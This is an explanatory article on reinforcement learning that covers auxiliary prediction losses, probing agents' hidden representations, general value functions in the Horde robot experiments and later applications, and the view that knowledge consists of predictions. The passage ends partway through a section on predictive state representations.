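# Auxiliary predictive losses and general value functions as sources of world knowledge in reinforcement-learning agents

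## How an agent's hidden layers are trained and read

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, a number it receives from its environment after each action. Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network. The network's hidden layers lie between its inputs and outputs, and their activations form the agent's representation of its situation. Simple classifiers can often read facts about the environment, such as the agent's position in a maze, from these activations, even when the agent was trained only on reward.

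Researchers disagree about where the facts that can be read from an agent's hidden layers come from. The agent may learn them because it needs them to earn reward. It may also learn them from an auxiliary loss, a second training objective that engineers often add to make the network predict something besides reward. Or the facts may already be present in the observations, in which case training contributes little. An older proposal gives prediction a larger role by treating an agent's knowledge as a large collection of learned predictions. Each prediction is a general value function, which estimates the future total of a chosen signal.

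### Reward, value and one learning step

At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. These transition probabilities are called the environment's dynamics. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice the agent usually receives a partial and sometimes noisy observation instead of the state, and many states can produce the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places that each require a different action. Many agents therefore have a memory, often a recurrent network that updates a vector of activations with every new observation.

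The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$.

Temporal-difference learning estimates values while the agent is still acting. After one step it compares the old estimate with a better one, made of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

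$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of a drive home in which the rewards are elapsed minutes, with no discounting. A driver leaves the highway and expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the car is behind a slow truck, and the driver expects another 10. The error is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, so with $\alpha = 1/2$ the estimate for "leaving the highway" rises from 15 to 17.5. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. A method that updates from the final outcome would move the estimate to 19, but only once the driver is home.

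The update neither needs nor stores a model of the dynamics. It uses the next state only through that state's estimated value, and quite different dynamics can produce the same values, a fact called value equivalence. This is the first reason to doubt that reward alone would teach an agent how its world works. It is not decisive, because an update to a network changes weights shared by all states, rather than a single entry as in a table, and so can reshape the whole representation.

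### One encoder, several heads

Picture the network as a trunk with branches. The trunk, or encoder, turns observations (and any memory of past ones) into a vector of hidden activations. One small branch, the policy head, turns that vector into action probabilities. Another, the value head, turns it into an estimate of the return. An auxiliary loss adds a third branch that predicts something else from the same vector. Training then minimises a weighted sum,

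$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{aux}},$$

and each head's error passes back through that head into the encoder.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) uses this layout. The third head outputs a short templated description of the agent's position, goal, subgoal, progress and inventory. The simulator supplies the correct text during training, and the policy never receives it as input. Deleting the third head after training would not change the agent's actions, so the auxiliary loss affects the agent only by changing the layers that the heads share.

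A toy calculation that ignores the policy head shows how the gradients combine at one hidden activation, $h = 1$. The value head multiplies $h$ by 0.5 and outputs 0.5, while the prediction head multiplies it by 2 and outputs 2. Both targets are 1. If each loss is half the squared error, the value loss has gradient (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25 with respect to $h$, which pushes $h$ up. The prediction loss has gradient (2 − 1) × 2 = 2, which pushes it down. With weights of $c = 1$ on the value loss and $\lambda = 0.1$ on the prediction loss, the encoder receives −0.25 + 0.2 = −0.05, so the prediction loss cancels most of the value loss's effect on this unit. In other units the two gradients might have the same sign. The effect on performance also varies in practice. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports an auxiliary loss that was crucial for learning in some environments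 and harmful in others, and conjectures that the extra objective helps the network retain information when the reward is uninformative.

A stop-gradient between the encoder and a head passes activations forward unchanged but replaces the gradient with zero on the backward pass. If the prediction head in the example has one, the encoder receives a gradient of −0.25, the same as it would without that head. The head still learns, but only from the features the encoder already provides. If the policy and value heads have stop-gradients instead, only the prediction loss trains the encoder.

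### Probes and their baselines

A prediction head behind a stop-gradient can measure what an agent's activations encode without changing the agent's network, since its gradients don't reach it. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues used one in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) to decode an agent's position in a maze from its activations. More often, researchers finish training the agent, freeze it, record its activations along with the corresponding facts, and fit a small classifier or regressor, called a probe, to predict the facts from the activations.

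Much of the critical literature on probing comes from work on language models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic difficulty that a probe's score, such as 87.8, can be judged high or low only by comparison with another result.

The simplest baseline for a probe is to always guess the most common class. If an agent spends 60% of its steps in one room, that guess is right 60% of the time. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) therefore reports how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy a probe closes, $(acc - maj)/(1 - maj)$, where $acc$ is the probe's accuracy and $maj$ is the baseline's. In the example, a probe with 80% accuracy closes half the gap. Allchin also estimates a ceiling by training the same kind of network directly on the true states. Without that ceiling, a failed probe might only mean that the network could never have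 held the information.

A second baseline is the same network with random, untrained weights. Belinkov notes that probes can decode a significant amount even from random features. An untrained recurrent memory also keeps some trace of recent inputs. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues therefore compare a trained agent's memory with that of an agent with random parameters.

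Researchers can also run the probe on the input alone. If a linear probe can decode the position directly from the observation, finding it in a hidden layer is unsurprising. Variants of this test use an intermediate layer as the baseline instead of the input. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) compares decoding from an agent's recurrent memory with decoding from the 500-number output of its image encoder. This comparison isolates what memory adds but not what training adds, because training shaped the image encoder too.

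The last worry is that a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the hidden layer represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each kind of input an arbitrary label, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as the check. Linear probes tend to be more selective than multi-layer ones, which is one reason researchers prefer them. The method does not carry over perfectly to agents. If each cell of a maze is given an arbitrary label and the hidden layer has a separate unit for each cell, even a linear probe will learn the labels, and selectivity will be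 low although the representation is excellent. Belinkov raises the general version of this concern, that control tasks suit properties of single words and are hard to extend.

### Where the agent is, where it will be, and what its actions do

An agent in a grid maze is at column 3, row 4, with a wall to the north. A probe might read its present state (that cell), a future state (the cell it will occupy five steps later), or the dynamics (a step east leads to column 4, and a step north leaves the agent in place). In papers, "knowledge of the environment" can refer to any of the three. The present state is by far the easiest to find, but a position contains no information about how actions change it.

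Results from probing hidden layers for future states can be misleading. If the policy always heads for the same door, the present cell determines the cell five steps ahead, and a probe with enough training data can learn that pattern itself. Its success would then reflect the agent's regular behaviour rather than knowledge of the dynamics, which also cover actions the agent never takes.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the next cell in a maze from an agent's hidden activations and an action. If the activations contain the current cell, a flexible probe can learn the maze's whole transition table from its own training examples. A sensible control is to give the same probe the true cell instead of the activations. If it does equally well, the activations may have supplied only the position. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) checks whether internal maps that represent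 actions combine as the real actions do. One of its test worlds has 121 states, the points of an 11-by-11 grid that wraps around at the edges, and ten reversible actions such as shifts and shears. The maps for an action and its inverse should cancel, and two maps should commute where their actions commute, as 21 of the 45 pairs do. In that paper's scheme, decoding the state more accurately than label controls shows only that the information is available to the decoder.

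The phrase "world model" blurs these distinctions, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to give it a testable meaning. Split a network into a first part $f_1$, from input to hidden activations, and a second part $f_2$, from activations to output. The hidden layer contains a world model if some simple function $g$, typically linear, maps its activations onto a simplified description of the world behind the input:

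$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, $w$ is the real living room, $\alpha$ is the camera, and $\varphi(w)$ is the robot's place on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function computes the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if no such function computes it from the output. An agent with an auxiliary head that outputs the agent's position fails the second condition by design, if that head counts as output.

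Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so by their definition a network that represents only the present state can have a world model. That definition is too weak for the dispute over reward and prediction. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists action-conditioning among the properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. A world model must therefore cover, for example, what would happen if the agent turned left instead of right. In this stronger sense, a world model is a representation from which one can recover the environment's dynamics, whether or not the agent plans with it. Li and colleagues' conditions on states also apply to dynamics.

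### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can decode information that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the network's own task, and others in which erasing a property that probes decoded well did not greatly reduce performance. To show that an agent uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the agent does.

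Allchin shifts the activations along the direction that a probe associates with a different state, then checks whether the agent's preferred action becomes the one that suits the new state. A random shift of equal size is the control. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) uses a cruder version, scrambling the output weights of 32 units in one layer of a navigation agent. Scrambling the units with the least spatial information left the success rate at 100%, with an average route of 1,065 frames. Scrambling the units with the most lowered the success rate by only 4.9% but lengthened the average route to 2,794 frames, so success rate alone would have hidden most of the damage. The result is good evidence that the agent uses those units, but weaker evidence that it uses their spatial information, since scrambling also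 disturbs anything else they carry. A null result would be even harder to interpret, because a network can hold the same information in more than one place.

### Four explanations for a successful probe

If a probe can decode an agent's position from the hidden layers of a network trained with an auxiliary loss, the information could have got there in several ways. The reward gradient may have built it into the encoder, because good actions depend on position, or the auxiliary gradient may have. The observations may contain enough information about position that a probe could decode it even from an untrained network. The auxiliary loss may also have changed the agent's behaviour, and therefore the data the network learned from.

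Li and colleagues point to Floris Takens's theorem that, under mild conditions, $2n + 1$ successive readings from a single sensor are enough to reconstruct an $n$-dimensional dynamical system. Many agents receive several recent frames at once, so their input may already contain the "hidden" state that a probe later finds. The input-alone and untrained-network baselines test for this.

Researchers separate the effects of the reward and auxiliary gradients by training matching agents with and without the auxiliary loss. If a probe works equally well on both, the auxiliary loss explains little of its accuracy. If it works better on the agent with the auxiliary loss, the cause could still be a difference in training data, which few studies rule out. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists better exploration among the benefits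 of auxiliary tasks. An agent that explores more trains its encoder on more rooms and finds more reward, which also strengthens the reward gradient. Allchin partly corrects for this by also probing agents on uniformly random play, so that every probe gets the same kind of data, but the encoders still trained on different experience. Training both networks on the same recorded trajectories would remove that difference too, because neither network's choices could affect what it observes next.

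## Horde: a robot that learns many predictions at once

Auxiliary losses use prediction to help train a network for another task, but in an older line of work prediction was the main task, and the learning system had no hidden layers. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) wanted a form of knowledge that a robot could learn from its own sensors without human labels. Logical languages are expressive, but statements in them are very hard for a robot to learn from raw sensor readings. Differential equations and tables of transition probabilities are learnable, but they describe one small step at a time, so deriving a fact like "I will hit something in a few seconds if I keep going" from them takes a lot of computation.

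Sutton and colleagues proposed representing knowledge as value functions, and hoped to extend this format to all knowledge of the world. Value functions are appealing because each one predicts a sum that the robot can observe. The prediction therefore has a definite right answer, and the robot can check and correct it from experience.

### Four choices that define a prediction

A general value function (GVF) has the same form as an ordinary one, but its designer is free to choose four "question functions":

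- the policy $\pi$, which gives the behaviour that the prediction is about;
- the termination function $\gamma$, where $1-\gamma(s)$ is the probability of stopping on arrival in state $s$;
- the cumulant $r$, the signal to add up at each step, which Sutton and colleagues call a pseudo-reward;
- the terminal reward $z$, a final amount to add in the state where the sum stops.

The GVF is then

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a,\;A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\;T\sim\gamma\right].$$

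The formula adds up the cumulant when the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$ until the sum stops at some time $T$. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.98 means a 2% chance of stopping at each step, which on average gives the same total as discounting by 0.98.

A GVF's stopping point marks only where its prediction ends. The robot carries on as before, and different GVFs can stop at different moments in the same stream of experience. In Sutton and colleagues' example of a race, one prediction might stop at the halfway point, while the runner's spouse might prefer one that stops when the runner gets home for dinner. In a board game, a cumulant of 1 per move and a terminal reward of 0 give the expected number of moves left, whoever is winning.

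Later papers usually drop the fourth function, the terminal reward $z$. White and Sutton (2017) explain in *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide* that the cumulant can include it. A cumulant of $(1-\gamma(s'))\,z(s')$ on arrival in $s'$ weights the terminal reward by the probability of stopping there.

### One update of the time-to-obstacle prediction

In the simplest robot example, the robot predicts how many time steps remain before it reaches an obstacle. The policy is always to drive forward. The cumulant is 1 on every step, and the terminal reward is 0. The front infrared sensor's reading rises as a wall gets closer. The termination function is 1 until that reading passes a fixed threshold, and then it is 0.

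Sutton and colleagues divided the sensor's range into 26 intervals to turn readings into features. Each reading falls in exactly one interval, so when the robot drives forward, the prediction is the weight stored for that interval.

Suppose that weight is 12. The robot drives forward for one step, about 30 milliseconds, and the reading moves into an interval whose weight is 9. The target is 1 + 9 = 10, so the error is 10 − 12 = −2. With the experiment's step size of 0.3, the weight falls from 12 to 11.4. If the reading had passed the threshold on that step, $\gamma$ would have been 0 and the next prediction would not have counted toward the target. The target would then have been 1, the error −11, and the new weight 8.7. This is the same temporal-difference update as in the drive-home example, with steps in place of minutes. It leaves out two refinements described below.

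The example also shows that the features limit how accurate the predictions can be. While the reading stays within one interval, the true number of remaining steps keeps falling, but the robot stores only one prediction for the whole interval. Only finer intervals would fix this, however long the robot drives.

### Learning about behaviour the robot isn't following

Sutton and colleagues give each GVF its own small learner, which they call a demon. A prediction demon estimates the consequences of a given policy. A control demon's policy is to take the action it currently estimates to be best, so it learns to maximise its cumulant. Demons can also use each other's estimates. For example, one might learn the chance of a bump within the next few seconds, and a second might use that estimate as its terminal reward to predict whether following a wall to its end will leave the robot near an obstacle.

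The robot can follow only one policy at a time, called the behaviour policy, but each demon has its own target policy. A robot that wanders at random will rarely drive forward all the way to a wall, but it will drive forward thousands of times for a step or two. Learning about a target policy from such fragments is called off-policy learning. Without it, the robot would have to follow each demon's target policy in turn.

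Ordinary temporal-difference learning can become unstable when the two policies differ. In a simple example, two successive situations share one weight $\theta$. The prediction is $\theta$ in the first and $2\theta$ in the second. There is no reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the correct weight is 0. If $\theta$ starts at 10, the predictions are 10 and 20, the target for the first situation is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the error is +8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 10.8, which raises the second prediction to 21.6 and so raises the next target too. If the robot continued from the second situation, it would learn that the prediction there is far too high. But if its behaviour policy always turns away at that point, the weight grows without limit.

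*A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning* (Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei, 2008) presented the first temporal-difference method that stays stable in this situation with computation that grows only linearly with the number of weights. Horde uses a descendant of that method, GQ(λ), which Maei and Sutton introduced in *GQ(lambda)* (2010). Each demon keeps three lists of numbers: the prediction weights $\theta$, a second set of weights $w$, and a trace $e$ of recently active features. With $\phi_t$ as the feature vector for the current state and action, one step goes as follows.

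First, the demon computes $\bar\phi_{t+1}$, the average of the next state's features over the actions that the *target* policy might take there. What the robot actually does next doesn't matter for this part. Then comes the error:

$$\delta_t = r(S_{t+1}) + (1-\gamma(S_{t+1}))\,z(S_{t+1}) + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,\theta^\top\bar\phi_{t+1} - \theta^\top\phi_t$$

Next, the demon updates the trace, which lets one error correct several earlier predictions:

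$$e_t = \phi_t + \gamma(S_t)\,\lambda\,\frac{\pi(S_t,A_t)}{b(S_t,A_t)}\,e_{t-1}$$

Here $b$ is the behaviour policy, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how long the trace lasts. The fraction is the target policy's probability of taking the action just taken, divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it. For a demon whose target policy always drives forward, a step in reverse makes the fraction 0 and erases the old trace, because later outcomes are not evidence about the earlier forward steps. If the robot drives forward a third of the time, a forward step makes the fraction 3.

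Finally, the demon changes both sets of weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\left[\delta_t e_t - \gamma(S_{t+1})(1-\lambda)(w^\top e_t)\,\bar\phi_{t+1}\right]$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\left[\delta_t e_t - (w^\top\phi_t)\,\phi_t\right]$$

The second weights, $w$, learn to predict the error. The term containing them in the first line accounts for how changing $\theta$ also moves the target. In the toy case with $\lambda$ = 0, once $w$ predicts the error of 8, this term is 0.9 × 8 × 2 = 14.4. The weight $\theta$ changes by 0.1 × (8 − 14.4) = −0.64 and falls to 9.36, so it now moves towards 0.

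The target policy for control demons is the greedy policy. White and Sutton note that in this case GQ(λ) generalises Greedy-GQ, the control method that Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues presented in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*.

### What the Critterbot learned

The Critterbot, the robot in these experiments, is comma-shaped and has three wheels that let it move in any direction. It has sensors for light, heat, infrared reflection, magnetic fields, sound, acceleration and the state of its motors, and it can drive into walls for hours without damage.

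For the time-to-obstacle prediction, the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting. Sutton and colleagues plotted three ranges of the infrared sensor, and in each one the learned predictions matched the number of steps the robot actually took to reach the wall.

A second demon predicted how many steps a spinning robot would need to stop. The experimenters started the robot on carpet, held it in the air after 338 visits to the high-speed region, and put it on a wood floor after 534. The prediction was accurate on carpet and adjusted after each change. This is a good demonstration of continual learning, but the demon's only features were eight ranges of wheel speed, so it could not distinguish carpet, air and wood. It kept one stopping time per speed range and overwrote it after each change, so it would have had to relearn the old value if the robot had returned to carpet.

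The third experiment tested off-policy control. The robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random, with a bias towards repeating its last action. Eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, using about 6,000 binary features. The run lasted 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours. Periodically, the experimenters switched learning off and let each demon control the robot for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. All eight learned to perform close to the best possible. One demon turned the robot until a magnetic reading peaked and stopped it there, while another, rewarded for wheel speed, kept it spinning.

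A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent. Training eight in turn would take about 200,000 steps, so learning in parallel from 100,000 steps only halved the total. The argument for Horde is that many more demons, even a thousand, could learn from the same 100,000 steps. Sutton and colleagues expected this but did not test it.

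In the last experiment, the robot chose at random among 27 actions for 61,200 steps, about eight and a half hours, in a pen with a bright light on one side. A control demon then learned from the recorded data how to maximise the front light sensor's reading. When the experimenters placed the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove to the light. Under the random policy, it wandered all over the pen in the same amount of time. The demon learned offline, in two passes over the recording, so this result is not evidence of learning in real time.

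The 2011 experiments measured the accuracy of at most eight demons at once. Sutton and colleagues mention running thousands on laptops but do not report how well those learned. Three of the same researchers later wrote that the work was suggestive but had not shown that the approach scales, because each experiment needed its own features, settings and behaviour.

### Two thousand predictions about one policy

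Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) studied prediction learning at scale in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. "Nexting" is a psychologist's word for how people and animals constantly predict what they are about to sense, such as the next note of a melody. The Critterbot followed the wall of a two-metre pen, completing a lap about every 40 seconds and taking 5% of its actions at random. Every prediction was about this one behaviour, so the plain temporal-difference algorithm TD(λ) was enough.

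The robot learned 2,160 predictions at once. They covered all 53 sensors and 487 randomly chosen features, each at four timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. All the predictions used the same learning settings and the same 6,065 binary features, exactly 457 of which were active at any moment. Predicting and updating took 55 milliseconds per cycle on a laptop, within the 100 milliseconds available.

The clearest result concerns a light sensor that saturated each time the robot passed a lamp. The learned 8-second prediction rose and fell ahead of the sensor reading. Modayil and colleagues also computed, offline, the best weights for the same features over the whole run of 3 hours and 20 minutes. By the end, the online predictions were nearly as good as those from the offline weights, with most of the improvement coming in the first 30 minutes. A learner with only one constant feature did badly,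 so the good predictions depended on the sensor features.

The offline optimum separates two sources of prediction error, as the ceiling does in a probing study. Error above the optimum can shrink with more experience, while the error that remains with the optimal weights comes from the features. The robot had to stop about every 14 minutes to cool its motors, and in one case it parked beside the lamp. The features carried no history, and the online predictions got worse for a while.

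Modayil and colleagues also tested a prediction whose stopping rule depended on the situation. The robot learned to predict how much power its motors would use before the light sensor saturated or roughly two seconds passed. A later journal version raised the count to six thousand predictions, updated ten times a second, according to the abstract posted by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

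All of these predictions are about following the wall, so they don't cover what would happen if the robot turned around.

### A thousand policies

Off-policy predictions come closer to describing the environment's dynamics because they cover actions other than the robot's habitual ones. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), White, Modayil and Sutton had the Critterbot move at random while it learned to predict its 53 sensors under five other policies: only driving forward, only reversing, only rotating one way, only rotating the other way, and only standing still. It made each prediction at three timescales, the longest about half a second, for a total of 795 predictions. They used GTD(λ), a close relative of GQ(λ), with the same 6,065 features, and each cycle took 45 milliseconds.

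To test such predictions, the robot has to stop what it is doing and follow the policy in question. It did this about every five seconds, for five seconds at a time, so tests took up half of the 7.3 hours. White and colleagues measured the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions failed to explain, where 1 means they explained nothing. The average over all 795 predictions finished below 1, and none diverged. Some had diverged in earlier runs with more aggressive step sizes, so some tuning is still needed despite the stability guarantees.

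To scale up, White and colleagues stopped using the tests. Instead, they derived a running estimate of the mean squared projected Bellman error, which the robot can compute without changing its behaviour. This error roughly measures how much each prediction disagrees with the next one, counting only disagreement that the features could represent. In a trial with 265 predictions, the estimate and the error measured by the tests fell in a similar pattern, and both responded when the experimenters reset the weights midway. The robot then learned 1,000 predictions over seven hours, each about a different randomly generated policy. Each cycle took 85 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

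The thousand-policy result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the projected error ignores whatever the features cannot express and so can reach zero while predictions are still wrong. The result shows that a thousand learners were all making progress at once, but nobody checked how accurate they were. Checking would have been impractical because a single test of the 2-second predictions would have taken over 30 seconds.

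In *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot*, Degris and Modayil (2012) trained 20 off-policy demons and measured their accuracy directly on separate data. All 20 eventually beat the best constant guess, with most of the improvement in the first half hour. They also timed up to 4,000 demons and found that update time grows in proportion to the number of demons.

These experiments show that a robot with a 2011 laptop can learn thousands of predictions about its own sensors in real time. Where researchers checked the accuracy of these predictions, it was usually good.

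### Fixed features, separate weights

The engineers fixed Horde's features before the robot moved, so these results don't show that prediction builds a good representation. Learning changed only the weights that turn features into predictions, and each demon had its own set. In the nexting experiment, 2,160 demons with 6,065 weights each made about 13 million weights in total.

A probe trained on the Critterbot's features would therefore score the same before and after learning, given the same sensor data, and anything it found would have come from the sensors and the engineers. For the same reason, none of the 2,160 predictions benefited from the others. Each demon is like a prediction head behind a stop-gradient, on top of a fixed table of sensor ranges. Researchers who later used GVFs as training signals for deep networks let the gradients reach the hidden layers, so the robot experiments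 can't show how those losses affected them.

Horde also left open how an agent should use its predictions. Sutton and colleagues let single demons control the robot and said that predicted impact and stopping times could make driving safer, but they called their remarks on using predictions only suggestive.

### Water plants, walking and worn-out engines

Recent applications mostly keep Horde's idea of making many predictions from one sensor stream, but they are cautious about acting on those predictions. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies a drinking-water plant in Canada that reports 480 sensor values every second. Readings drift with the seasons, and jump when the plant reverses its flow to clean the filters or when an operator wipes a dirty sensor. A learner that kept updating during deployment predicted more accurately than one trained only on past logs.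 The stopping-time demon similarly had to adapt to changing floors. GVF predictions also had lower normalised error than forecasts of the reading exactly $n$ steps ahead. This comparison slightly favours GVFs because a weighted sum of future readings is smoother than any single reading and probably easier to predict, as Janjua and colleagues acknowledge.

Someone still has to choose the learning rates, and bad ones can't be safely tested on a town's water supply. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, built models of a water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, from a week of its logs and used them to compare learning rates for GVF predictions of membrane pressure, water temperature and turbidity. Models that stitched together recorded transitions generally ranked the learning rates correctly. Two neural-network models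 did not, and their simulated readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. The "online" runs used as the reference replayed held-out data, and the agent took no actions in the plant.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework for Adaptive Walking Control* (Jones, Pilarski and colleagues, 2025) used GVF predictions to help a network classify terrain, as a step towards exoskeletons that adapt to it. Ten people walked over ramps, stairs and uneven ground wearing muscle, pressure and knee-angle sensors, and GVFs learned to predict the 30 sensor signals about half a second ahead. The network's accuracy was 66.9% from the sensor signals alone and 73.4% with the predictions added. Accuracy improved most for walking down a ramp, from 46.7% to 60.2%. The test used recorded data, without a moving exoskeleton. The GVFs also processed the signals using 5,000 fixed reference points that the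 network using only sensor signals lacked, so part of the gain may come from those extra features rather than from prediction.

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same prediction as time-to-obstacle to predictive maintenance. The cumulant is 1 for every operating cycle until a machine fails, so the GVF predicts the machine's expected remaining life. A separate GVF for each type of failure has a cumulant of 1 only when the machine fails in that way, so without discounting it predicts the probability of that failure. Temporal-difference learning helps here because it can update from two neighbouring stretches of sensor data, while ordinary supervised training needs a record that runs to the failure. On all four test sets of NASA's simulated turbofan engines, with complete records, the network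 trained by temporal-difference learning had a lower average error in remaining life than the same network trained on final outcomes. The difference ranged from 0.212 against 0.287 in one set to 0.218 against 0.223 in another.

Unlike Horde, the model that Yan and colleagues built predicts both remaining life and failure type from heads on one trained encoder, so the errors from both kinds of prediction shape the same features. The heads also had to share one value of $\lambda$, and the value that worked best for remaining life, 1.0, made the failure-type predictions worse, so Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for those. The harm may have come through the shared encoder or simply from worse targets for the failure-type head, and their comparison doesn't separate the two. Demons with their own weights on fixed features can't harm or help each other by changing the features.

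## The argument that knowledge consists of predictions

A robot can learn thousands of predictions at once, but whether they amount to knowledge of its world is a philosophical question. The answer also affects how to interpret auxiliary losses. A prediction loss teaches a network knowledge directly if all knowledge of the world is predictive, but otherwise it may just be a convenient way to get better features.

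### Accuracy as a kind of truth

A value function is precisely defined as the reward that would follow an action under a given policy. Sutton and colleagues call an agent's estimate of this reward accurate to the extent that it matches the true value, so the estimate's meaning doesn't depend on a programmer. By contrast, if a programmer stores the label "near a wall" in a robot's memory, the label means something only to the programmer.

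The same holds for any GVF, so Sutton and colleagues proposed extending the approach to "a theory of all world knowledge". Such a theory requires that GVFs can express every piece of knowledge, but the reasoning shows only that every GVF expresses a definite piece of knowledge.

Checking a prediction's accuracy is also difficult. Sutton and colleagues define accuracy as the expected squared error over many states and actions, and concede that one can rarely measure it exactly. If a robot predicts a bump with probability 0.7 and then bumps into something, that single outcome is weak evidence about whether 0.7 was right.

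### Building a doorway out of touch

Defenders of the theory get from sensor readings to concepts by making one prediction the target of another. In Horde's example of two linked demons, "near an obstacle" is just the first demon's estimate of the chance of a bump, so nobody has to tell the robot what an obstacle is. The second demon predicts what that estimate will be at the end of a wall. If the estimate is 0.9 in corners and 0.1 in the open, and half of all walls end in corners and half in open space, the second demon learns to predict 0.5.

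Ring (2021) goes much further in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* and hypothesizes that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. On this view, "My keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. The paper calls GVFs "forecasts". It grew out of a collaboration with Sutton and was mostly written by 2013.

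Ring supports the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a robot that has a camera with scrambled pixels and a finger with a touch sensor. It can roll forward or back, turn 30 degrees either way, or extend the finger. Ring defines 47 forecasts in layers, including these:

- *Touch* is the probability of feeling something if the robot extends its finger now.
- The *touch map* predicts what the touch forecast would be after one turn, two turns and so on, all the way round.
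- *Touch adjacent* is the probability that the robot can turn to face something it can touch.
- *Distance* is the number of forward steps until the touch-adjacent forecast is high.
- The *wall* forecasts predict how long the robot can keep rolling with something touchable close beside it.

The robot can then represent a "room" and a "doorway" as simple combinations of forecasts. A room has walls near enough on all four sides, and a doorway has something close on the left and right and a room a few steps ahead. The camera helps the robot estimate the forecasts, but they are all ultimately about the touch sensor.

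Ring never built the robot. The thought experiment assumes a perfect learning algorithm and enough experience at each layer, and Ring chose all the forecasts by hand. Ring makes a good case that something close to "doorway" can be defined in terms of touch, but gives no reason to expect that a robot would come up with the definition itself.

### Predictions in place of a hidden state

The robot still has to compute a forecast from some description of its current situation. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed that predictions could also serve as that description. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few tests, from which the agent can calculate the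 prediction for every other test.

Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right with equal probability, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The agent never sees the position. It observes 1 if it resets the system when it is already at the right-hand end, and 0 in every other case. Two tests are enough to track this system:

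| Floats since the last reset | Chance of a 1 if the agent resets now | Chance of a 1 if it floats once, then resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

No two rows have the same pair of numbers, so the agent can work out from the pair how many times it has floated. Its history contains no other information about the hidden position. An agent that remembered only its last ten steps could not do this exactly, because ten floats and twelve floats would look the same.

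Updating the pair requires a nonlinear rule. With more tests, the rule becomes linear and easy to follow. Let $q_k$ be the probability of observing 0 if the agent floats $k$ more times and then resets. After one float, what used to be two floats away is only one float away, so most of the predictions just move down a place:

$$q_0 \leftarrow q_1,\quad q_1 \leftarrow q_2,\quad q_2 \leftarrow q_3,\quad q_3 \leftarrow 0.25 - 0.0625\,q_0 + 0.75\,q_2$$

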